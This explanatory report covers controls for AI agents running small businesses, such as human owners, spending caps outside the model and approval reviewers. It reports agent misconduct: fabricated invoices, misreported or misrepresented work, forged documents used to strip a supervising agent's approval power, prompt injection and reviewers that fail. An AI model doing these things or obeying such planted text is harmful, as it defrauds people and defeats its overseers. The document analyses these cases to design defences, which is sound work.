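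Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble with its agent, Mona, which ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026). The staff understood the kitchen better than the agent did and could correct it, but only after the eggs had arrived.

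Accounts differ on how much of Andon Market is run by its AI agent, Luna. According to the store's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. One of the clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna's post is the weakest evidence of the three because agents can misreport their work, though the clerk saw only part of that work. A log that separated human decisions from the agent's would settle the question. Luna's post was a reply to someone who had asked for such a log.

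### A dismissal that took several prompts

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, which the company believed was the first time an AI boss had done so. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Before the firing, it had only given warnings and arranged extra training.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the legal and ethical implications and carried out the dismissal.

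Andon Labs started the review, asked for a second answer after the first and put the dismissal into effect, so it is misleading to describe this as an AI firing someone. A request to reconsider a warning also hints at the answer the asker wants, and language models tend to follow such hints. The episode is weak evidence of what Luna would have done alone, except that Luna did very little for months. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

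The delay mattered to the employee and their colleagues as well as the employer. The employee kept the job longer, but may reasonably have concluded from months of warnings that lateness had no serious consequences. Colleagues who arrived on time may have had to cover the missing hours. Goryachev, a commentator on the case, considers the final decision defensible on the published facts and finds the delay more worrying. A written policy did not help while the agent failed to retrieve it and no person was responsible for applying it.

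By September 2026 the shop's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to SFGate. The latest report, KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), from 2 December, includes a photograph of the shop's tablet showing the figure $26,247.21. If that is the remaining balance, the shop has lost almost $34,000 more since September, but it could be something else, such as total sales. Luna now runs on Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer model than the Claude Sonnet 4.6 it used in August. The earlier failures therefore occurred with an older model, though a newer one would still need someone to notice when it overlooked a policy.

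### What Andon Labs' role as employer protects

Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer of everyone who works at Andon Market. It guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protections. In its launch post, Andon Labs promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added "For now".

Under this arrangement, if Luna forgets to schedule someone or spends the money on candles it can't sell, the staff still get paid by a company that has assets and that they can identify. The employer can also refuse to carry out a dismissal, the agent's most serious decision about a worker. Andon Labs said it would have intervened if Luna had made an incorrect or unethical decision.

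The arrangement benefits applicants less, because guaranteed pay starts only when they are hired. An applicant Luna rejected after an interview might not know that an AI made the decision, and so would have no reason to ask a human to review it. The arrangement also does not specify who may watch the camera footage or how long the shop keeps it. Employment law may answer some of these questions, but staff need to know the answers before a dispute.

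Guaranteed pay also doesn't give a worker a way to contest an ordinary instruction. The clerk who stays on the sales floor is probably right to do so, and he handled the conflict by ignoring Luna. This works while his employer is running an experiment and expects the agent to make mistakes. At another firm, the task system might record only that he failed to complete a task, and someone reviewing his performance months later could find a list of refusals without reasons.

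A usable procedure would let the worker send an objection to a person, and would store the worker's reason with the task. The worker could hold off on the instruction until that person decided, at least where following it could be dangerous, as with prising off an electrical cover. If the person upheld the objection, they would also correct the agent's memory, because otherwise the agent might send the same request after the next photograph.

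A small firm that copies Andon Market would have to supply these protections itself. In September Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other organisations hand a business over to agents with access to email, phone and banking. It is initially a research preview with a waiting list. A café that used Pion would presumably remain the employer of its own staff. Workers could then appeal only to the owner, who might have bought the system to spend less time managing.

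### A named person for every task and rule change

These cases support giving every task and every rule change a named human owner. The owner can leave the work to an agent or an employee, but is told if it stalls, settles any dispute and answers for the result. The owner stays the same when the task changes hands, so two agents cannot pass the responsibility back and forth along with the work.

For the café, the records might look like this.

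| | Task: get two quotes for cups | Rule change: raise the price-rise threshold from 10 to 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Assistant manager | Agent drafts the new wording |
| Human owner | Café owner | Café owner |
| When the owner hears of it | Friday passes without quotes, or the assistant manager objects | Before the change takes effect |
| What happens meanwhile | The agent orders only enough cups to avoid running out | The 10 per cent rule still applies |
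| What ends it | The owner accepts the quotes or cancels the task | The owner accepts or rejects the wording |

The orchestration software should refuse to create a task whose owner field is empty or contains an agent's name. It should also send the alerts itself, since an agent that forgets a policy may also fail to report a missed deadline. Work that fits no role should go to a default owner, which would have given the work of Radius Red's missing role a temporary owner. Every owner also needs a deputy to cover absences.

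In a one-person firm, every record will name the same person, and a founder who gets alerts about every task will soon stop reading them. The founder can own routine work by category, such as all stock orders under $500, and hear only about exceptions. Changes to rules need individual attention, because one change can affect every later task. An owner could have read Steve's new rule about deadlocks, for instance, in perhaps a minute.

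A named owner may still lack the time or knowledge to do the job. Andon Labs had people who could step in, but the lateness continued for months. Each owner should therefore also have a date for checking each category of work, even if no alert has arrived. If nobody in the firm will own a category on those terms, the agent should not assign that work.

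## Permissions and spending limits enforced outside the model

A café owner who agrees to answer for all stock orders under $500 needs to know that the agent cannot place one for $5,000. A limit written in the agent's instructions cannot guarantee this, because the model may misread it or lose it when earlier context is summarized. An outsider can also override the limit by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read (prompt injection). These failures don't affect a separate program that checks each payment against a limit the agent can't change.

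### Rules in words and rules in software

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an agent that books a flight. If the traveller puts card details in the prompt and tells the agent to keep to a budget, an attacker might trick the model into revealing the card number, and the budget will hold only if the model behaves as expected. The paper proposes letting the agent buy from particular booking services that store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit.

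Written instructions are still useful because software can't easily enforce "prefer suppliers who deliver quickly". South and colleagues find that machine-readable permissions work well for resources a firm can list, such as folders, databases and websites, but less well for open-ended tasks. The lists also grow long, and each new system needs its own. The researchers therefore suggest that a model translate the owner's plain sentence into a formal rule, which the owner corrects and approves before ordinary software enforces it. They leave the reliability of such translations to future work, so the owner has to check the rule as well as the sentence.

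A firm can enforce an agent's permissions and spending limits in the harness, at the service that accepts the agent's credentials, or at the bank that issues its card. Each has different information. The harness can look up the task and the firm's list of suppliers. The service can check which operations a credential permits. The bank receives the merchant's name and the amount and can keep a running total, but it usually has no record of what the firm bought or how long the contract lasts. A firm that relies on only one of the three will miss some kinds of mistake.

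### A payment request passes through a policy check

When the café runs low on cups, the model outputs a request to use the payment tool, with the supplier's name, the bank account, the invoice number and the amount, $460. Before any money moves, the harness sends the request to a policy check, an ordinary program that compares it with the owner's rules.

The program first identifies the agent from the session that the harness opened, because a model can write any name in its request. Next it checks whether the agent may use this tool for this payee and account. Then it compares the amount with the limit for one payment and with what the agent has already spent. It then allows the request, denies it, or holds it for a person.

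| Request from the purchasing agent | Scope | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the cup supplier $460 | Approved payee, usual account | Within the limits | Allow |
| Pay the cup supplier $460 at a new account | Account not on the owner's list | Within the limits | Hold |
| Pay an approved repair firm $1,800 | Approved payee | Above $500 | Hold |
| Raise the $500 limit to $2,000 | No permission to change limits | Not applicable | Deny |

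Here $500 is both a hard cap for the agent and an approval threshold. The agent can never pay more than that on its own authority, but the owner can. The reviewer may still miss an error in a held payment, but the software should at least release exactly the payment the reviewer approved.

The request with the new bank account is the forged supplier email from the earlier example. The check stops it only because the owner keeps the account list somewhere the agent cannot edit it.

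When several agents share a spending limit, the running total needs a lock, as a task queue does. Suppose the agents have spent $1,600 of a $2,000 daily limit, and two of them each request $400. If the program checks both requests before it records either, it approves both and the total reaches $2,400. It has to reserve the first $400 before it considers the next request. It should also refuse payments when it cannot read the total, even if that delays a legitimate purchase.

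A check on the payment tool won't stop an agent that has another way to pay. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that an agent with control of a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them. If that browser has a saved card or an open banking session, the agent can buy cups without calling the payment tool.

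### Least privilege and the agent's own login

Least privilege is the security principle that each person or program should have only the access its work requires. The café's purchasing agent needs to read stock levels and supplier terms and to request payments, but not to read the payroll, delete email or change its own limits.

The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a fixed program, because people value agents for working out their own steps to a goal. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ask how to apply it when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A small firm can start by giving the agent too little access and see which requests the software refuses, though some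 tasks will stall in the first weeks. A person should decide each time whether to widen the access, because an agent that can widen its own access has no real limit.

IMDA advises firms that use OpenClaw to run several agents with narrow roles instead of a single "all-powerful" one. Running several agents adds handovers and misunderstandings between them. A firm can get some of the benefit with one agent by giving it a different credential for each kind of work, so that a run started to answer customer email cannot make payments. South and colleagues describe a similar separation between an assistant's work and personal credentials.

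Many owners give the agent their own login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, calls this common and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. If the café's agent logs in as the owner, the supplier's records will show that the owner placed every order. The agent also has all the owner's powers, and to shut it out the owner may have to change a password that several other programs use. Access to the owner's inbox is particularly dangerous because banks and suppliers send password-reset links there. Running the agent under the owner's account on a laptop creates much the same problem, because the agent can then open whatever the owner can.

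NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all linked to the person or system that operates it. The supplier's record can then show that the café's purchasing agent placed an order on the owner's behalf. The owner can restrict or suspend the agent's account without affecting anyone else's.

Giving an agent a separate identity does not by itself limit what it can do or spend. Naïve advertises agents that sign up for tools, pay for services and file documents "as themselves", but its launch notice mentions no cap on what they may spend. A separate bank account can limit spending if the owner keeps little money in it. An account with $2,000 and no overdraft can't pay out $3,000, whatever the model or the harness does.

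Credentials also differ in how long they work. Many services issue an API key, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Often the key never expires, gives access to everything the service offers, and works for whoever holds it. NIST warns that people leave such keys in configuration files, logs and files in markdown, the plain-text format OpenClaw uses for agent memory. If an agent writes a key in its notes and the firm backs up those notes in Git, deleting the line does not remove the key from older versions.

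A short-lived credential limits the damage if it is stolen. If the weekly stock check takes ten minutes, the agent needs a credential that works for ten minutes, and a thief who finds it the next day cannot use it. Some program must still hold a longer-lasting secret to issue each new credential. The firm should keep that secret where the agent cannot access it, as Anthropic's engineers do with their vault.

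### Signed delegation

A supplier that receives an order from an agent may want to know whether the café authorised it. Signed delegation lets the supplier check this using a credential that records who authorised which agent to do what, and until when. The owner signs the credential with a secret number called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the credential since.

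South and colleagues build their version on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people connect apps to their accounts and sign in to one service through another. The café owner first logs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there. The owner then signs a delegation token that refers to both their identity records. It might allow purchasing agent 2 to order packaging from one supplier, at up to $500 an order, until 30 June. The supplier's website checks the signature, the identities and the expiry date before it accepts an order. The token can also specify where the website can check whether the owner has withdrawn permission.

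Such a token makes it harder to impersonate the café, and it gives the supplier a reason to refuse an order outside the stated scope. But if the supplier's software checks the signature and ignores the $500 limit, the token doesn't enforce that limit. A valid signature also proves only that the owner granted the permission, which may still be a bad decision, as when an owner signs for "all purchases".

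A firm can use the same technique within its own harness. Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates*, software documentation that borrows its terms from a payment protocol, describes how. The operator signs a list of allowed tool calls with a spending cap for the task and, optionally, an expiry. If any call in a proposed set of actions is not on the list, the software refuses the whole set.

### A purchase under Google's AP2

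Google announced the payment protocol, AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. Eco, a vendor that explains the protocol on its site, dates version 0.2 to April 2026. AP2 produces a signed record that someone approved a payment. Eco notes that it does not move the money, which is left to a card network or bank.

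AP2 calls its signed permissions mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and with which card. Each begins as an open mandate, which sets conditions, and ends as a closed one, which names an exact purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps for a purchase with nobody present. At the café they might run as follows:

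1. The owner asks for ten cases of cups for no more than $500, from either of two online suppliers. The agent drafts the open mandates.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows the owner the conditions. The owner confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the mandates receive a signature. They include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
3. Overnight, the agent fills a basket at one supplier's shop. The supplier returns a signed statement of the items and the price.
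4. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact basket.
5. The company that holds the card details compares the payment with the owner's conditions and issues a payment token. The supplier does the same for the items. If a condition fails, the purchase stops, and the supplier can ask for the owner to return and confirm.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to carry out all these checks, even at a merchant that uses a language model for other work. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. In its worked example, the mandate lasts one hour, names one merchant and permits up to $200, and the agent buys a pair of trainers for $199.

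The agent drafts the conditions that will later bind it, so a misunderstanding about quantity or price can enter the mandate before anyone signs. The safeguard is that the owner reads the screen before signing. In one version of the protocol, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key instead of the owner's, and the supplier relies on that company's assurance that the owner agreed.

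AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions that software can check, including a range for each payment, a total budget, allowed payees, dates and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. The budget applies to a single mandate, so an owner who signs ten mandates with budgets of $1,000 each has authorised $10,000, and the firm has to track its overall total elsewhere. The specification defines the payment range in whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that confused the two units could enforce a limit that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

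The protocol helps only where the merchant and the payment company support it. A wholesaler that emails invoices and expects bank transfers gets no benefit from it. Version 0.2 also has no standard way for a purchasing agent to delegate part of its permission to another agent.

### What three spending caps allow

Suppose the café's card has hard caps of $500 a charge, $2,000 a day and $15,000 a month. The possible loss from a mistake depends much more on how often someone checks the spending than on the $500 cap, because the agent could repeat the mistake, within the daily and monthly caps, until someone notices.

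| Time between reviews | Most the agent can spend before anyone looks | What sets the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $2,000 | The daily cap |
| One week | $14,000 | Seven days at the daily cap |
| One calendar month | $15,000 | The monthly cap, which the agent could reach on the eighth day |

With weekly review, the monthly cap gives almost no extra protection. The figures also assume that each review happens just as the daily cap resets. If the owner reviews at nine in the morning and the cap resets at midnight, the agent can spend $2,000 on Monday after the review and another $2,000 early on Tuesday. A limit on spending in any 24-hour period prevents this. The monthly cap has a similar gap at the end of the month. If the owner is away for the last week of May and the first week of June, the agent can spend $28,000 without exceeding the cap in either month.

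The agent can also easily get around the $500 cap by accident, because splitting a bill is a normal way to solve a payment problem. If it tries to buy equipment that costs $1,800, the card issuer declines the charge. The seller may then offer to split the bill into four payments of $450. Each payment is below $500 and the total is below $2,000, so the issuer approves all four.

A cap on the total paid to each vendor catches this. If the café allows $500 per vendor in any seven days, the first $450 payment goes through, but the software holds the second because it would bring the total to $900. The period should be longer than a day, or the seller can take one payment each morning. Regular suppliers will need higher caps, based on their past invoices. The software should also match vendors by bank account or merchant number where it can, since one seller may trade under several names.

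An agent with a spending limit for each vendor also needs an overall cap. Dakota's developer documentation on payment mandates for agents explains that every new payee brings a new budget. If the limit is $500 per vendor per week, the agent can spend a total of $5,000 a week with ten vendors and $10,000 with twenty. Dakota therefore requires an overall cap before anyone can add a payee. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, because the agent has not spent any of the new payee's allowance.

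Contracts are a bigger problem, because a small first payment can commit the firm to many more. A 12-month software contract at $450 a month first appears as a single $450 charge, but it commits the café to $5,400. An agent is unlikely to sign four such contracts a day for a week, but caps are meant to limit unlikely behaviour too. If it did, the card would show 28 charges totalling $12,600, within every cap, and the café would owe $151,200 over the year. The monthly cap would never stop the payments, because they would still total $12,600 in each later month.

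The firm therefore needs a limit on commitments, separate from the limit on charges. When the agent proposes a contract, the policy check should multiply the regular price by the minimum term, add any set-up or exit fee, and compare the total with the cap. It would treat the software contract as a $5,400 purchase and hold it. The firm should also add up its existing commitments. Dakota counts scheduled payments against the budget for the period in which they fall due. That method would set aside $450 in each of the 12 months, so the agent could not plan to spend the same money twice.

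The card issuer cannot apply this rule, because it receives the first charge but usually not the contract. The harness can apply it only if it has the minimum term, and an agent that reports the term may have misread a renewal clause. AP2's published conditions don't cover contract length, though developers can add their own. A single-use card number would block the second payment, but the café might still owe the other $4,950. For a small firm, the safest rule is that the agent may compare subscriptions but only a person may sign up.

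The owner should set the review schedule and the cap together. An owner who can afford to lose $3,000 unnoticed, and who reviews the spending weekly, could lower the daily cap to $428, but that would block the ordinary $460 order for cups. A weekly cap of $3,000 works better because the agent can still place a large order on one day. It is better still to renew the allowance only after the owner completes the review. If the owner falls ill, the agent then stops at $3,000 instead of receiving another week's allowance. A deputy needs the power to renew the allowance, or the café may run out of cups.

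### A startup's forty-line spending check

The software that enforces a spending limit outside the model can be short. *I Gave Myself $500 and a PC*, a post by AI CEO Autonomous, describes a startup in which one agent develops products and decides what to buy. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote the post itself in April 2026, on the first day of a one-week trial. According to the post, no human edited it. A person had given the agent a computer and $500, capped its spending at $50 a day, and set a rule that the model must not make payments directly.

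To buy something, the agent calls a 40-line script that contains no AI. The script checks the daily cap, then either records the expense or returns and logs a denial. At $50 a day, the agent could spend at most $350 in the week, so the cap protected at least $150 of the $500 even if every purchase was a mistake.

The design is sound, but the post is weak evidence that it works. The agent had spent nothing when it wrote the post, so the script had not yet controlled a real purchase. AI CEO Autonomous says the agent cannot bypass the script but does not explain who can edit the file or where the payment details are. The agent had deleted several parts of its own software that day, including OpenClaw, which suggests it had broad control over the computer. If it could also edit the script, the $50 cap depended on the agent choosing to obey it. To make it a hard cap, the person would need to run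 the script under a different user account and let only that account read the payment credentials.

Five AI reviews endorsed the design's separation between deciding and paying, but this is weak evidence because language models may share the same blind spots. A daily cap also doesn't limit what a contract commits the startup to pay later. The script would allow a $45 monthly subscription, but a 12-month term would commit the startup to $540, more than its entire budget.

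### What NIST and Singapore ask for

NIST's work on agent identity is still mostly a set of questions. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked for comments on how to tell agents from people, how to link an agent's permissions to the person who delegated them, and how to record its actions so that nobody can alter the record without detection. They plan a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. The paper imposes no duties and concentrates on large organisations, which have more control over their agents and systems than a café does.

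Progress has been slow compared with the spread of agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, but still describes the demonstration project as planned. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, also shows it as open for comments, though NIST has published a summary of those it received. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", to mean AI. For now, the most practical advice for a firm is in NIST's blog post, which warns against shared logins, permanent keys, broad access and constant requests for human approval.

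Singapore's framework gives more direct advice. The government launched it in January 2026 as guidance for organisations (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and version 1.5 followed in May with feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA asks firms to judge each use of an agent by factors such as how much harm an error could do, whether anyone can undo the error, and whether the agent can change data or only read it. It then advises firms to restrict the agent's tools and access before deploying it.

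For OpenClaw, IMDA recommends using dedicated accounts and credentials and requiring human approval, enforced where possible by the system rather than the prompt. It also advises against running OpenClaw unmodified in critical systems, including those that handle financial transactions. A café that installs it with the standard settings and connects the company card would be going against this advice.

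The framework includes a case study from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software and uses its own agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe an error would be, whether it was reversible, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60 per cent of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. Another 30 per cent wait for an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes. A reviewer checks a sample of the automated work in a biweekly audit.

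The method would suit a small firm because it needs only a list of actions and three questions about each, but its results depend on the answers. Dayos, for example, counts access requests as fully reversible. A company can withdraw access later, but it cannot make someone forget a confidential file they have read. The account of the product comes from Dayos itself, and the case study gives no error rate.

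Neither framework binds a firm by itself. Compliance with Singapore's is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, though organisations there remain legally accountable for what their agents do. AP2's "must" requirements apply only to companies that choose to implement the protocol. A bank, insurer or large customer could still make any of these recommendations binding by writing it into a contract.

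### What a five-person firm could adopt

A café with an owner, an assistant manager and three other staff can get most of the protection it needs from existing accounts and cards, without building its own identity system. The bank account should come first, because it limits the loss even if every other control fails. The owner opens a separate account without an overdraft, deposits the agent's allowance for one review period, and gives the agent a card that draws only on that account and has its own spending limits.

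The agent needs its own login for email, bookkeeping and each supplier's site, with the narrowest role the service offers. Some services charge per user, so this may raise monthly bills. Where a supplier allows only one login per customer, the agent can prepare the order and a person can submit it. The agent should run on a separate computer or a rented server, away from the owner's saved passwords.

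The owner then keeps the list of payees and their bank details in a file or service that the agent can read but not change. The same place can hold the vendor totals and the ban on new contracts. If the café's software has no policy check, a developer can write one about as short as the startup's script, but the café will need someone to maintain it. Signed delegation can wait until the café's suppliers and payment company support it.

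IMDA recommends testing the controls by trying actions they should block. The café can ask the agent to pay $501, to send $1 to an account that is not on the list, and to split an $1,800 bill into four payments. It can also ask for a 12-month subscription, with a person ready to cancel before the order goes through. If the agent declines, that shows only that the model followed its instructions, so the owner should also submit the same requests directly to the payment software, with no model involved. The owner should repeat the tests whenever someone changes the agent, the card or the rules.

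## When a person or a second agent must approve

The café's policy check lets the $460 cup order through and holds an $1,800 repair bill until a person or a second agent approves it. The hold protects the café only if the approver can recognise a bad payment and will refuse it.

### What an approval request must show

Suppose the agent asks the owner to approve the 12-month contract from the earlier example, for scheduling software at $450 a month. If the owner's phone shows only "Approve $450 for scheduling software?", the request omits the other 11 payments. A usable request would look more like this:

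| Item | What the owner sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Sign a 12-month contract with this vendor, starting 1 June | The pending order |
| Full cost | $5,400, of which $450 is due today | The vendor's contract |
| Reason | Two shifts went unfilled in May | The agent, with a link to the rota |
| Alternatives | A monthly plan at $520, or the current spreadsheet | The agent, with a link to each offer |
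| Can the café undo it? | Yes for 14 days, then no | The vendor's contract |
| If nobody replies by Friday noon | The agent does not sign | The owner's rules |

The agent has to supply the reason and the alternatives. Other software should fill in the rest where it can, in case the agent has misread the contract.

Each approval should also cover only one act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. The café's software should therefore tie each approval to a payee, an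 amount and an expiry date.

If the approver doesn't reply, the agent should normally treat the request as refused. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the run if no user can reply. A café needs some exceptions, because if the fridge fails on a Sunday, waiting for the owner may cost more than the repair. The owner can prepare for this by naming a deputy and agreeing in advance on a repair firm and a price.

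An approval rule based only on spending misses harmful acts that cost the firm nothing. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how the start-up Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that the providers blocked it. It then invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but no spending limit would have stopped the agent from sending them. A firm therefore has to require approval for some types of action whatever they cost, such as invoices to new customers, mass emails, contracts and dismissals.

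### Approval, veto or later sampling

Requiring approval before the agent acts can prevent a loss, but the agent must wait for an answer to every request. Under a veto arrangement, the agent announces what it will do, waits for a set time, and goes ahead unless someone objects. Work can then continue while the owner is on a plane, but the owner's silence could mean either that they agree or that they never opened the notice. A veto suits a stock order that the agent prepares on Monday and sends on Tuesday. It is a poor way to approve a new payee, because a forged request would go through if the owner was too busy to read the notice that day.

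Checking a sample of the agent's acts afterwards takes the least time. It doesn't directly prevent errors, but it measures how often the agent makes them. If the agent makes 100 payments a month and the owner checks ten at random, the owner has a one in ten chance of finding a single bad payment. If ten payments are bad, the chance of finding at least one is about two in three. Sampling therefore works best for small, frequent acts that the firm can reverse. Software should pick the sample at random, without the agent's involvement.

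The café could use all three. It could check a sample of cup orders under $500, allow a day to veto larger orders from known suppliers, and require prior approval for new payees and contracts.

### Project Vend with and without a supervisor

Many small firms have no one to spare for approvals, so a second agent is an obvious candidate. The main evidence on how that works comes from Project Vend, the office shop that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs.

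The first phase had no supervisor. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic reported that it lost money. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. One employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

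Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the project's second phase, a person still had to agree to every purchase because Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, could not pay suppliers itself. The phase began with newer models and better tools. Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that showed what the shop had paid for each item. It could also ask customers to pay before it ordered.

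Anthropic also added a "CEO" agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items halved. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so much of the generosity moved from discounts, which give up part of the revenue, to concessions that give up all of it.

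The shop did start to make money, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the CEO. It says one of the most helpful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting for a new product. The quoted prices and delivery times went up but were more realistic. A separate agent for custom merchandise also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of work.

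These are informed judgements rather than measurements, because nobody can isolate the CEO's effect. The models, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, and staff grew tired of haggling.

One proposed deal passed both agents even though it was illegal. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price set now. Seymour, the second agent, called the idea "Brilliant!" and was ready to proceed until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

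### Forged documents in a newsroom

In November 2025 Anthropic lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose columnist Joanna Stern described the trial in an article that To Vima republished. Nearly 70 journalists tried to get free goods from the first version, which had no supervisor. They persuaded it to cut every price to zero, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, Anthropic installed a newer model and added a second agent, Seymour. For a while the agents refused discounts and special orders. Then a reporter gave Claudius forged company documents that appeared to change the purpose of the business and suspend Seymour's power to approve. Claudius passed them on to Seymour, the two agents discussed them, and Seymour accepted them, after which everything was free again.

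Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agents had too much text to keep track of, and Anthropic added that the model had fewer guardrails than its public versions. The design was also weak, because Seymour learnt of its own suspension from the agent it was supposed to supervise, and the rule about who could approve was only text. In the café, the list of approvers should be in the policy check, where only the owner's login can change it. A forged resolution then could not change who can release a payment.

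Few customers would spend hours trying to get free snacks, but a fraudster might spend that long trying to get a large payment. Newer models resist some attacks much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an outside evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts to plant hidden instructions succeeded against its latest models with an automated reviewer switched on. But that evaluation covered instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Claudius was meant to serve the journalists, so their messages are harder to screen out.

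### Why a second agent may repeat the first one's mistakes

Anthropic says Seymour judged poorly because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Even unrelated models can give the same wrong answer if they rely on the same supplier file.

Models can also be biased towards their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of the same project, shows how a mistake can survive self-review. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a limit on answer length, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures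 as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer that saw only the write-up might well have accepted that finding.

Using a more capable model as the reviewer does not reliably prevent it from favoring its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could increase it.

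An AI reviewer can still be useful if it has a narrow job and reads the right material. Claude Code's reviewer is a Claude model, but it receives only the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When its engineers put the explanations and the tools' output back, the reviewer did worse on their test of agents that overstep instructions. Seymour, by contrast, heard Claudius's arguments at length and had sales targets of its own.

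The narrow reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 per cent of real cases in which an agent had gone too far, but that rate is rough because it represents about nine of only 52 cases. A similar reviewer for the café's payments would read the owner's rules, the original invoice and the pending payment, but not the agent's reasons for paying. It could catch a wrong amount but would probably miss a well-forged invoice.

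### How people answer permission requests

Human approvers have a different weakness: they stop reading the requests. Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests according to Anthropic's engineering article, and 97 per cent according to its August 2026 announcement. Those rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

Anthropic tested whether people notice a harmful permission request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught six that the reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 per cent.

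Anthropic published this result while making the automated reviewer its default setting, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing to lose and were working on someone else's code. A founder whose savings are at stake may read more carefully than they did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

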